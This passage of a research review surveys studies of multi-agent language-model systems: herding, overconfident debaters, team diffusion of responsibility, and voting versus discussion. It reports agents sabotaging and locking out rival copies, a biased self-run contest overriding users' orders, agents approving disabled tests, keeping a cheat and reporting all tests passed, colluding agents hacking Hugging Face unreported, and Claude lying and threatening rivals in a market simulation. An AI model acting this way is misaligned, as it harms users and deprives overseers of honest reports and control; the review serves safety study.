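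*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) comes close to the opposite conclusion. It measured how eight small models changed their confidence in a claim after hearing another agent's confidence, and used the measurements to simulate 10,000 agents. The shape of the network had almost no effect on the agents' final average confidence. When as many as 10% of the agents always gave the claim a 95% chance of being true, the average moved by at most 0.15, but the agents often failed to reach consensus. For one Qwen model, the share of runs that reached consensus fell from 90.7% to 16.7%.

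Some of that drop may come from how consensus was defined. A run counted as a consensus only if the standard deviation of the agents' confidence was below 0.12. If a tenth of the population is fixed at 95% and everyone else agrees on 30%, the standard deviation is already about 0.2.

The two results can probably be reconciled. Passaro's agents must pick one of two words and gain by matching, so once a group tips, all of it switches, whereas Dhayalkar's agents can settle anywhere between 0 and 1. Ten percent would also have been too few to tip many of Passaro's conventions when the stubborn agents had random positions. Stubborn members may capture a group if the question has no intermediate answers and only keep it from agreeing if it does, though neither study tested this directly.

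A model can also be the stubborn member without being instructed to. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (2026) found that how far an agent shifts depends more on its own susceptibility than on which model is influencing it. Some models shifted readily even when they had been confident. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) mixed large, medium and small models, such as Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, in equal numbers and started each size on a different label. In the sample runs it presents, the whole population adopted the large model's label. If large models are simply harder to move, a mixed team could end up following its strongest member without anyone designing it to.

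### Agents with nothing to get right

Most of these agents had no problem to solve. De Marzo's prompt lists the opinions of strangers and asks for one in return. The agent sees neither its own previous opinion nor anyone's reasons, so it can't stick to its view or be persuaded by an argument. Repeating the most common entry may be the natural way to answer such a prompt. The agents followed the majority under all five wordings the researchers tried, but some opinion pairs moved into or out of the trap region, so the shares of pairs at risk are rough even for these models. They also don't indicate how often a team with a real task would get trapped, or whether a good argument would free it.

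*Physics of Agents* (2026) fitted a similar model to agents answering questions and found that, on questions with a right answer, agents who held it had more influence than agents who didn't, which made the groups more accurate. In De Marzo's terms, the truth would act as a leaning that makes wrong majorities harder to sustain.

That protection requires agents that can recognize the truth. In Dhayalkar's simulations, populations of four of the eight models usually became confident in false claims, while populations of the other four rejected them. The two smallest models raised their confidence about as much for false claims as for true ones, so they were apparently agreeing with whatever they heard. All eight models were small, with at most 9 billion parameters, and size alone didn't determine which ones failed.

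It also remains unclear whether better models will make populations safer. Hashemi and colleagues found less herding in more capable models. De Marzo and colleagues found that the larger model in a family usually followed majorities more, although the difference was pronounced in only one of three families. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024) had already linked majority-following to ability, in a setting where agents had no information favoring either option. These results may be compatible. De Marzo's agents did little or no reasoning before answering and had only the list as evidence, so a more capable model might just read the list more faithfully. Hashemi's agents had lyrics to judge, and most of the models that best resisted herding reason before answering.

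## Agents set against each other, and teams in which nobody objects

The agents in those simulations could only state a choice. Agents at work can also undo each other's changes, use up a shared budget or approve something unsafe, and they may have conflicting orders.

### Two debaters who both expect to win

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ran 60 policy debates between ten models from early 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. They assigned the sides. Each debater gave three speeches and, after each one, privately bet between 0 and 100 on its chance of winning.

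Only one side can win, so well-judged bets would average 50 across all debaters. The actual bets averaged 72.9 after the opening speeches and 83.3 after the closing ones. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides put their chance of winning above 75% by the end. Models that debated copies of themselves raised their bets from 64.1 to 75.2. Even when Prasad and Nguyen told them that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, their bets rose from 50.0 to 57.1.

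The timing of the bets may explain part of this. Each model bet after writing its speech but before reading its opponent's speech from the same round, so its latest arguments were always unanswered. That could explain why the bets were high, but hardly why they rose, because the timing was the same in every round.

When models were also told to consider why their opponent could win, their bets rose only from 67.0 to 70.1.

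An agent can bet on winning without believing its side is right, just as a lawyer can expect to win with a weak case. The experiment also didn't test agents without an opponent, so it doesn't show that opposition caused the rise in confidence. Confidence rises in other kinds of discussion too. In the records that *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* examines, it rose by 5.5 points when the group ended up right and by 10.5 points when it ended up wrong.

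Stated confidence is also a poor guide to who is right. In the debates that *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) analyzes, agents that claimed at least 90% confidence after discussion were right about 58% of the time, while those that claimed 60% to 70% were right 63% of the time. An agent's confidence after the discussion correlated at 0.69 with its confidence before, but at only 0.10 with whether it was right. So when Agent 3 in the database case goes from 80% sure to certain, the other agents learn almost nothing from this about Wednesday's copy.

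Rudeness can help an agent win a debate. In *Beyond Inefficiency*, Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold (2026) simulated thousands of debates on subjects such as whether museums should be free. Two agents argued assigned sides until they agreed, and in some debates one was told to be uncivil. The uncivil agent won 60% to 64% of the time with Llama 3.1 and GPT-OSS, and about 75% of the time with the smaller Mistral model. Debates with an uncivil agent also took longer. With Mistral, the average rose from 8 turns to 20 at the highest level of incivility.

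The study suggests that heavy incivility may have backfired for GPT-OSS. However, as evidence it cites the win rates of the sides for and against the motion, which don't show how often the uncivil agent won.

Hostile instructions rarely changed an agent's answer in Qian's experiments, but those agents could finish with different answers. In this study, the debate continued until one agent gave in, and an agent arguing an assigned side may have had no view of its own to keep. The agent that spoke first also won more often, 58% to 69% of the time. A group that argues until someone yields may therefore favor the rudest or earliest speaker, whether or not that agent is right.

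### Three copies with three different orders

In its software conflict test, Anthropic ordered three copies of one model to rewrite the same program in different languages and let them act on their opposition. At first, no agent knew that the others existed. Each run lasted four hours, and Anthropic ran the test 120 times per model.

The conflicts tended to develop in the same way. An agent found that something was interfering with its work and concluded that someone was doing it on purpose. It restored its own version and disabled its rival's. The others did the same, and soon the agents were writing programs that attacked their rivals' work automatically. Some agents disguised these programs or made them look like another agent's.

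Many conflicts ended when one agent cut off the others' access. A copy of Claude Mythos Preview noted that this would be "potentially harmful to real colleagues", but weighed that harm against a conflict that might never end. In other runs, all but one of the agents gave up and refused to escalate further. The remaining settlements were truces that every agent accepted. In many of these, the agents apologized, removed their hostile programs and asked for a person to step in.

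Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours, and 98% of Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce.

Anthropic argues that restraint doesn't come with capability, although these figures make it look as if it does. The Mythos models often locked the other agents out before resolving the conflict, and some of those runs still count as truces because the agents later reversed the lockout. More capable agents can also use force sooner. A lockout did no lasting harm in a test, but an hour-long lockout in a hospital or a bank might. So although the newer models were better at ending conflicts, they may not have been better at avoiding them.

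### What a change of belief could settle

The agents' assumption of hostility was false, at least at the start. An agent that loses its work can compare two explanations, a saboteur and a colleague with other orders, using the odds form of Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{P(\text{saboteur}\mid\text{loss})}{P(\text{other orders}\mid\text{loss})} = \frac{P(\text{saboteur})}{P(\text{other orders})}\times\frac{P(\text{loss}\mid\text{saboteur})}{P(\text{loss}\mid\text{other orders})}.$$

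A colleague with orders to rewrite the same program in another language is about as likely as a saboteur to overwrite the work. The last fraction is therefore close to 1, and an agent that thought saboteurs were rare should keep thinking so. But if it retaliates anyway, its colleagues see disguised programs and blocked accounts, which a saboteur is much more likely to produce, so acting on the false assumption creates evidence for it. Copies of one model also tend to make the same assumption, so there may be nobody in the group to question it.

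Better beliefs helped, because agents reached truces when they recognized that the others had conflicting orders and weren't simply hostile. But agreement about the facts can't remove the conflict. If all three agents became certain that the program would run fastest if written in Rust, the agent ordered to use TypeScript would still have that order. Rules such as DeGroot's and Friedkin and Johnsen's describe how opinions change, but at most one of the three orders can succeed, whatever the agents believe.

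In several runs, Mythos 5 agents tried to settle the matter themselves by holding a contest to see which language performed best. The Rust agent looked for measures that seemed neutral but would probably favor Rust. The losing agents accepted the result and stopped following their users' orders. This is better than sabotage, but the users may have chosen their languages for reasons other than performance. Only the people who gave the orders could properly decide between them, so the agents should have stopped and asked, even if that meant waiting.

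The escalation in Anthropic's test thus came partly from a mistaken belief and partly from a conflict that no rule for revising beliefs could settle. A less stubborn agent might have dropped the belief sooner, but if it had also become less committed to its orders, it would have failed its user.

The two debate experiments also told agents to win. None of these three tests shows agents that are only trying to find the right answer pushing each other to extreme positions, as Agents 1 and 3 do in the database case. That may happen, but there is little evidence for it.

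When the newest models share a goal with the other side, they tend to make the opposite mistake. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in small teams where one teammate followed a script that created a problem. In the negotiation tasks, the model had to find the split of supplies with the highest total value for both sides. The teammate pressed for a worse split, tried to make the model feel guilty, and threatened to leave. The flagship models of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic asked about the teammate's needs in 99% of runs and then accepted its worse split in 81%.

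For example, Claude Opus 5.5 proposed a division of camping supplies worth 39 points, the best possible, but accepted one worth 37 after the teammate threatened to walk away. Giving in did little harm here, since the resulting deals still averaged 95% of the best possible total. Setting Opus 5.5 to reason for longer raised its rate of giving in from 90% to 96%.

Models from the same developer can therefore fight over a program and give way in a negotiation. Their instructions probably matter, and so does what the other side can do. A concession can appease a teammate who threatens to leave, but not a program that keeps deleting an agent's work.

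### Agents that serve different people

Agents often share something without having contradictory orders. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied scenarios in which several people with different requests drew on one limited resource, and a reasonable compromise was always possible. It compared a team in which each person had their own agent with a coordinator, a single agent that served everyone, across 77 scenarios and up to five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol.

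The table gives results for teams whose agents could message each other. Each pair of figures lists Opus 5 first and Sonnet 5 second. The first two rows show the value achieved as a share of the best possible. The clinic row shows how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient moved to make room for them got a new one.

| Shared resource | Coordinator | Separate agents | Most successful remedy |
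|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight computing budget | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% | A lead told to rank jobs by value |
| Queue for a software release | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% | Telling the agents the order of priority |
| Clinic calendar | 84.3%, 74.2% | 70.5%, 65.3% | Explicit booking procedures |
| Group orders and bookings | Honored one person's special request about twice as often as the team | | Blocking payment until the agent had read its messages |

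Little of this came from agents arguing too much. In the teams that shared a computing budget, many agents did nothing, especially in large teams. With Sonnet 5, 66% of agents took some action in teams of four, compared with 10% in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents also stopped or shrank colleagues' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did this about once every two runs, and Opus 5 agents never did.

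Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, perhaps because the agents freed the budget for more valuable jobs. A developer who rewarded only the group's total could therefore end up training agents to override each other.

A lead with no jobs of its own improved the computing teams at every size. With an instruction to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator, but teams of sixteen didn't. In the release queue, Opus 5 agents did about as well without a lead as long as they knew the order of priority. Sonnet 5 agents did too, if they were also told to drop the least important change.

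At the clinic, 17 to 52 agents each represented one caller, and the calendar was full. Booking an urgent patient meant moving a routine appointment, which many agents avoided by suggesting a waiting list or a later day. In some scenarios, the facts showing that a patient was urgent arrived over several calls. In 80% of the cases where Opus 5 teams missed such a patient, at least one agent had all the facts by the end of the run. In most of the hidden-profile failures, by contrast, the decisive facts never came together.

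Messages between agents didn't help either. Opus 5 teams succeeded 81.0% of the time without them and 69.5% with them, though agents without messages could still read shared notes about patients.

The remedy was a set of instructions to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from other callers, and finish the booking before ending the call. Success rose to 95.3% with Opus 5 and 91.8% with Sonnet 5, well above the coordinator's rate without those instructions.

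In the group orders, the special request might be to eat early because of medication. Someone nearly always sent this request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had seen it before paying in only 47% to 67% of runs, depending on the model. Letting only a lead place the order was no better than running the task again. With Opus 5, 47.4% of previously failed runs honored the request when only a lead could order, compared with 45.5% when the task was simply rerun. Making the agent read its messages before paying raised the share to 73.1%.

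The remedies therefore depended on what had gone wrong, and none involved telling agents to be more or less stubborn. A lead gave priorities to a team that had none, but couldn't help if the decisive message was unread. Paliskara and colleagues point out that there may be no lead when the agents belong to different people or companies. The check on unread messages needs only a change to the shared platform.

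### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Agents that share a goal can still fail because none of them takes responsibility for it. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that teams behaved less ethically than single agents in a set of 12 tasks. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) then looked for the cause, using five Claude models.

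In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked them to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so treating $n$ of the 100 test patients cost an average of

$$\frac{4000n + 500(100-n)}{100} = 500 + 35n$$

dollars. The budget allowed 14 treatments, but 28 patients had sepsis. Catching 27 of them would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

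Each team had a project manager and eight coders, who each wrote one part of the program. With Mythos Preview, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less with two weaker models. But in another task, where agents built a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation while attracting readers, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's behavior alone or in one team is therefore a poor guide to its behavior in another team.

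Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to others who could also deal with it. The coders mostly kept to their own parts. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data and to discover that it missed sepsis cases. When they did discover this, they were also less likely than single agents to try to fix it. In the database case, this would be like five agents each confirming that one night's copy opens while none tries to restore the whole database.

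To estimate how much these behaviors mattered, the researchers compared arrangements before and after accounting for whether anyone in a run had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. The table shows the extra share of sepsis cases each arrangement caught compared with an ordinary team, in percentage points.

| Arrangement | Gain over an ordinary team | Gain left after accounting for testing, noticing and fixing |
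|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with a safety lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The three behaviors account for 84% of the single agent's advantage, but little of the benefit of the document in which the manager set out safety requirements for the whole program. So the document probably worked by making each coder more cautious.

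Two things weaken this evidence. The model that labeled these behaviors in the transcripts had the number of cases each program missed. It was instructed not to reason backward from the result, but those numbers could still have influenced its labels. Testing and fixing also explained the gap much less clearly in the news task.

The results for different remedies don't depend on those labels. Having coders, separate reviewers or the manager review each part didn't reliably help, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. The group chat narrowed the gap in the sepsis task with two models but was unreliable overall. Neither making every coder personally responsible for safety nor requiring coders to report concerns to the manager worked reliably.

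A safety lead was one coder who was responsible for the finished program and was allowed to change any part of it. Adding a safety lead helped more than any other single remedy in the sepsis task, though the benefit varied by model. Combining the lead with the safety document worked most reliably in both software tasks. When the task was writing consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead raised the ethics scores of teams using Opus 4.1 above the single agent's.

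More criticism among colleagues therefore couldn't replace giving someone the whole problem and the authority to act on it. Agents in these teams also stayed silent because they had no objection to raise, not because they were conforming in the usual sense. For example, a coder who never runs the finished program doesn't see how it fails.

### Failing to notice and failing to act

Wu and colleagues' benchmark separates teams in which nobody sees a problem from teams in which someone sees it and lets it pass. Across all 19 models, at least 46% of failed runs came after the model had shown it recognized the problem. For the flagship models, the figure was 62%.

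The balance depended on the kind of problem. When models failed at tasks that required initiative, such as picking up an absent colleague's work, they had recognized the need in only 12% of cases. Wu and colleagues looked more closely at six models and found that they acted in 73 of the 76 runs in which they noticed a need. Encouraging agents to speak up would do little good in these tasks, because those that failed usually hadn't noticed that anything needed doing.

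By contrast, when a scripted teammate pressed for something unsafe, models mostly identified the danger. The flagship models refused in at least 93% of tests and reported misconduct every time, but some became less reliable when more teammates joined in.

In one software task, a teammate asked the model being tested to approve switching off a required test. Opus 5.5 approved in 22% of runs when one teammate asked, and in 43% to 48% when four, eight or sixteen teammates backed the request. When one teammate asked and fifteen others stayed neutral, it approved in 8%, so the size of the team alone didn't explain the increase. As in Asch's experiments, adding supporters beyond the first few made little difference. Claude Fable 5.1 went from never approving to approving in 11% of runs with sixteen teammates in favor, while GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon never approved.

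Similar pressure affected models' decisions in a simulated emergency. The rules forbade a fourth attempt to insert a breathing tube, but a teammate asked for one. The Chinese model GLM-5.3 allowed it in 19% of runs when one teammate asked and in 42% when fifteen others agreed. Opus 5.5 never allowed it when only one teammate asked, but did in up to 6% of runs when others joined in.

In a large team, an agent can also miss a problem that it would have reported if it had seen it. Wu and colleagues asked models to review their teammates' test records, including one from which a teammate had deleted evidence of a forbidden change. They counted a false all-clear when a model opened only some of the records and didn't report the deletion, but still made a claim about all of them. The two Claude models tested, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, gave no false all-clears with up to four teammates, but gave them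 in 21% of runs with eight and 74% with sixteen. Astra and Sol always opened all sixteen records. In separate control runs, the flagship models reported the deletion whenever they opened the altered record, so getting them to open every record would probably help more than making them more willing to object.

In another set of tasks, the flagship models took over work in which a weaker model had already cheated, for instance by making a program return a wrong answer to pass a faulty test. They handled this correctly in 81% of tests, compared with 97% when they started the same tasks themselves. In one case, Opus 5.5 recognized that the test contained an error but kept the cheat and reported that all tests passed. Astra removed the cheat and let the faulty test fail.

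### Who objected in the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes what OpenAI and an outside team from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, found. OpenAI had meant the agents to work independently, but about 1,200 of them found each other on a secret message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

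Investigators found only a handful of agents that considered telling OpenAI, and none that told it. Many knew the attack was outside their assignment. One acknowledged this and then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." That looks like conformity, though the agent also had its own motive to continue, since the task was impossible.

The agents sometimes objected to particular steps. When one proposed emailing a real person through a compromised account, another vetoed the idea and the first obeyed. Another agent refused to delete or restart Hugging Face's systems because of the ethical risks, but kept using the access it had gained. A single objection could evidently stop an action, but no agent seems to have raised one that stopped the whole attack.

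Anderson reviewed this and other cases for the Cooperative AI Foundation in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (August 2026). He likewise found no evidence so far that any agent had tried to report or stop the group. One possible reason is that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so the agents most likely to object may never have known about the group.

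We therefore can't tell from the incident how often ordinary agents would stay silent. OpenAI had also switched off its monitoring during the test and used models that were less likely to refuse cyberattacks. The outside investigators examined only a small part of the record and relied on AI agents that sometimes missed evidence, so they may have overlooked a report or an objection.

In another case Anderson discusses, perhaps no agent was in a position to object. A hacking group that Anthropic exposed in November 2025 used Claude to split an espionage campaign into tasks that looked harmless, and gave them to other Claude agents. An agent that saw only its own task had little reason to refuse it. As in the sepsis teams, willingness to dissent is of little use to an agent that can't see the whole.

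OpenAI believes the Hugging Face attack happened partly because training agents to work under another agent's direction made them defer to each other. Wu and colleagues report that METR similarly found "a general inclination to help their 'peers'" among agents. Training agents to resist each other can also cause harm. Claude lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals in a simulated market after Anthropic trained it to withstand hostile agents and to run businesses. These behaviors disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8.

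## Comparisons of voting, judging and discussion

Agents that have to produce one answer as a group can vote on their first answers, have a judge choose among them, or discuss them before voting. Discussion usually takes the most compute because every agent has to read what the others wrote. It is worth the extra compute only if it beats both a vote on the first answers and using the same compute to generate more first answers.

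### The argument that discussion adds nothing

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) argue in *Debate or Vote* that discussion does not change an agent's expected chance of being right. In their model, an agent's belief works like an urn of colored balls, with one color for each possible answer. The agent answers by drawing a ball at random. It then reads the group's answers, including its own, and adds a ball of the matching color for each one.

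Suppose the urn holds $A$ balls, a share $p$ of them stand for the right answer, and the agent reads $n$ answers. If the agents who gave those answers are also right with probability $p$ on average, the agent can expect $np$ of them to be right. Its expected new share is then

$$\frac{Ap+np}{A+n}=p.$$

An agent with ten balls, seven of them right, has a 70% chance of answering correctly. If it reads five answers and all are right, its chance rises to 80%. If only two are right, it falls to 60%. Over many questions, the gains and losses cancel out, so mathematicians call this chance a martingale.

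The theorem covers individual agents, but discussion can make the group's vote slightly less accurate. If five of these agents vote on their first answers, the majority is right 83.7% of the time. After one round of discussion, this falls to 82.6%, because all five have read the same answers and an unlucky first round misleads them all.

The result depends on agents counting answers and ignoring the reasons for them, so a right answer attracts no more support than an equally common wrong one, however good the argument for it. It also requires each agent's peers to be as accurate as it is, although Choi and colleagues prove a similar result for a measure of the whole group's belief when agents differ. Real agents respond to reasons, so discussion can help if right answers are more persuasive than wrong ones and do harm if they are less persuasive.

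Choi and colleagues tested groups of five agents on seven sets of questions, using small models that are now old. Agents running on Qwen2.5-7B averaged 72% accuracy alone. A vote on their first answers averaged 77%, compared with 74% after two rounds of discussion and 71% after five. Agents running on Llama-3.1-8B averaged 62% alone, 72% with a vote, 69% after two rounds of discussion and 68% after five.

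Discussion did better on some question sets, raising the Qwen group's accuracy on common-sense questions from 83% to 86%. On arithmetic, however, the Qwen group's accuracy fell from 99% on the first vote to 67% after three rounds of discussion, below the 81% of a single agent. Chance influence among equal agents can't easily explain so large a loss, so reading each other's work probably did some harm in itself.

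In another test, Choi and colleagues froze an agent's answer as soon as it was right. The Qwen groups averaged 83% after five rounds. This requires an answer key, so they also tried a rule that any group could use: an agent keeps its answer if it matches the majority answer from the previous round. Groups that followed this rule averaged 75% after five rounds. The rule recovered most of the accuracy lost through discussion, but the groups still did no better than a vote without discussion.

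### Comparisons with stronger alternatives

*DeliberationBench* (Kaushal and Singh, 2026) found a much more lopsided result. Five small models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each answered 270 questions. In the simplest method, GPT-4o picked the best of the five answers. In the most elaborate, five agents each defended one of the answers in a structured debate, and GPT-4o then picked the winner. The simplest method won 82.5% of comparisons and the debate won 13.8%, although the debate used about two and a half times as many tokens. Two methods in which GPT-4o-mini ranked or scored the answers won even less often.

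The figures are weaker evidence about discussion than they seem. GPT-4o also scored the comparisons, so it was partly grading its own earlier choices. When Claude 3.5 Haiku scored them instead, it agreed with GPT-4o in 68.4% of cases. All the methods selected from drafts that no agent could revise, so the experiment didn't test whether discussion corrects mistakes. It does suggest that a capable judge who can read the drafts gains little from hearing advocates for them.

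*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) compared a three-round discussion among three agents, which produces nine answers, with a vote on nine answers that the same model wrote separately. The table gives average accuracy across 23 small and medium-sized open models.

| Questions | One answer | Discussion | Vote on nine separate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
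| School mathematics | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| Academic subjects | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Common sense | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Discussion did about as well as the vote on three sets and worse on the fourth, while using 3.4 times as many tokens. The agents did learn from each other, correcting mistakes in 7.6% of cases and introducing them in 4.0%. But extra independent answers improved the vote at least as much.

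Long discussions can also fail because a model can only handle a limited amount of text at once. When the transcript filled that space, agents returned empty answers, which counted as wrong. In some of the seven-agent groups, at least 93% of the final answers were empty. Before Ferreira and colleagues corrected this, discussion seemed to trail a comparable vote by 1.8 points. Afterwards, the gap was less than 0.1. Some older reports that more rounds make groups worse may reflect the same fault.

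### Where discussion has done better

Results for discussion look better when the answer is a number. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026), three small models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, first gave separate estimates, then exchanged messages averaging seven words in a chat room until they agreed on a figure. They estimated the number of disks in a jar, rated machine-learning papers, looked for sabotage in records of an AI agent's work, and forecast the 2026 football World Cup.

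In all four tasks, the figure each group agreed on was on average more accurate than the mean of its three first estimates. In the World Cup task, combining the forecasts of four groups was more accurate than combining twelve separate forecasts in 31 of 44 cases. In the jar task, models that saw each other's numbers without talking also improved, but by less, so the conversation itself seems to have helped.

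This comparison matched the number of agents but not the number of tokens, and it had no condition in which models reconsidered their estimates alone. The mean is also a fairly weak baseline, because a single bad estimate can pull it far off. Using the median might bring some of the same benefit without any discussion.

Groups of three copies of the same model gained nothing from talking. In three of the four tasks, the best model's estimates beat the mixed group's consensus. Google's model was the best at counting disks and forecasting football but the worst at the other two tasks, so picking one model in advance would have been risky. A developer who has past questions with known answers could reduce that risk by testing the models on them first.

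Programming may also suit discussion. In *An Exact Generate-Transform Decomposition of Small-LLM Team Scaling Across Orchestration Architectures* (2026), groups of thirty small agents reached 76.1% on programming problems after one round of reading each other's work. That was 2.4 points better than agents that revised alone, and all five models showed a gain. On hard question answering, revising alone was better. Perhaps agents can verify another agent's correction more easily in code because they can trace what each line does. However, an arrangement with half as many calls to the model did about as well as the full discussion.

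More rounds of discussion rarely add much. In Ferreira and colleagues' experiment, mixed teams' accuracy rose from 84.6% on their first answers to 87.2% after one exchange, and three further rounds didn't improve it. *L-MAD* (2026) found that extra rounds lowered accuracy in legal reasoning, while extra agents helped slightly. But in *When Order Matters* (2026), accuracy on 50 graduate-level science questions rose through the fourth round, though the test didn't include a vote using the same amount of compute.

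### Different models or a better model

Mixing models seems to matter more than how long they talk or how many colleagues each one sees. Bertalanič and Fortuna describe the correlation between agents' answers in a group of $N$ as

$$\rho_N = cN^{-\beta}.$$

If $\beta$ is 0, the correlation stays the same however many agents join, and the group can never be worth more than $1/c$ independent agents. For discussions between copies of Qwen2.5-7B, $\beta$ was close to 0 on all three sets of questions. The table shows how the ceiling $1/c$ changed when groups mixed Qwen, Llama and Ministral agents in equal numbers.

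| Questions | Ceiling for copies of Qwen | Ceiling for mixed teams |
|---|---|---|
| Hard academic subjects | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Hard arithmetic | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| Graduate-level science | 1.2 | 1.8 |

Mixing raised the ceiling but didn't remove it, since $\beta$ stayed near 0. On hard arithmetic, agents that read "colleagues'" answers to different questions kept as much variety as agents that reviewed only their own work. Ordinary discussion therefore reduced variety because agents read answers to the same question, not because they had more to read.

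A higher ceiling means the answers are more varied, but not necessarily better. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time, two others are each right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority vote of the three is right 86.8% of the time, so adding the weaker models gives a worse result than using the best model alone, even though the errors are independent.

Kohli found this kind of dilution in panels of model judges. On three of four data sets, the best judge clearly beat the majority vote of all nine, in one case by 84.2% to 77.7%, and on the fourth the two were almost equal. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors closely resembled those of Claude and GPT-4o, raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points.

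The same trade-off explains a result for Mixture-of-Agents, a method that combines answers from several models in successive stages. Qian cites a 2025 study of a variant called Self-MoA, which combines repeated answers from one strong model and can outperform a mixture of models. If the other models are much weaker, including them lowers quality more than their variety helps. Discussion doesn't reliably solve the problem either. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, teams compromised between the expert's view and everyone else's even when they knew who the expert was.

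Mixing models can help when no member is much better than the others. In Ferreira and colleagues' experiment, some teams of weak and middling models beat their best member by at least 10 points on knowledge questions after discussion. In the same cases, voting without discussion gained more, with an average of 16.4 points compared with 13.5 for discussion. Across all 80 three-model teams, discussion scored about one point lower than a vote of the same size.

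Telling copies of one model to play different characters is an easier way to create variety, but it lowered accuracy. Three nearly identical characters reduced it by 4 to 7 points on three sets of questions, and more varied characters reduced it somewhat less. So the loss came from playing a character, and variety partly offset it. Zengqing Wu and Takayuki Ito proposed in 2025 that performance rises with diversity up to a point and then falls. Ferreira and colleagues found no such fall as the characters became more varied, although assigned characters are only one kind of diversity, and a weak one.

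### Disagreement as a guide to checking

Disagreement within a panel can help identify answers that need checking, even when the judges' errors are correlated. Kohli's nine judges were right on 90.9% of the items on which they all agreed, but on 63.1% of the others. A reviewer with limited time would do well to start with the items on which the judges disagreed.

Discussion can erase this information. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026), seven models from seven companies judged whether computer programs were correct, first separately and then over three rounds in which they saw each other's verdicts and reasons. Their verdicts were checked by running each program on its full set of tests. The table covers the 291 programs for which every judge gave a readable verdict in every round.

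| | Before discussion | After one round | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous verdicts | 39.5% | 95.2% | 99.3% |
| Programs with a 4–3 split | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Majority right | 91.8% | 92.4% | 92.4% |

Before discussion, the majority was wrong about 24 programs, and at least one judge dissented on 16 of them. After three rounds of discussion, the majority was wrong about 22, and the judges were unanimous on all of them. Accuracy hardly changed, but the votes no longer distinguished mistakes from correct verdicts.

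Shu also tested whether an outside check could still correct the panel. The check ran each program on a fifth of its tests, which is fallible because a bug may only appear in the other tests. Its verdict then replaced one judge's vote, and Shu repeated this for each of the seven judges. A single vote can only change the majority when the split is 4–3, so the change in accuracy is

$$\Delta A = P(\text{4–3})\,\big[P(\text{fix}\mid\text{4–3}) - P(\text{break}\mid\text{4–3})\big].$$

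The check could correct the panel's decision on two programs before discussion, but it changed no decisions after any round of discussion. Two corrections are too few to show how valuable the check is, though it follows from the formula that the check can't help a panel with no close votes.

The influence of other judges explains only part of the lost disagreement. When judges reviewed a similar set of programs a second time without any information from the others, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 43% to 84%, about four fifths of the increase that discussion produced. The other judges mostly influenced the direction of the changes. In the discussion, 96% of changed verdicts moved toward the majority the judges had been shown.

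The size of the effect probably varies. More than half of the original 600 programs dropped out because a judge's output was unreadable, and the judges had disagreed more about those programs. Other groups also keep more of their disagreement. In *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), groups of three different models were still split two to one on 39% of questions after two rounds. Their instructions gave them different roles, one of which was to resist conformity.

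Shu recommends checking programs before the judges take a second look. If discussion has to come first, the system can at least save the original votes, which takes almost no resources, and use them later to decide what to check.

### Letting a minority overturn the majority

He and colleagues found that when groups in their experiment stayed split, the minority was right in 175 of 686 votes, or about a quarter. Always siding with the minority would therefore do far more harm than good. GPT-4o, after reading the full discussions, was better at choosing when to side with the minority, but it still overturned more majorities incorrectly (94) than correctly (70), possibly because it shared the agents' blind spots.

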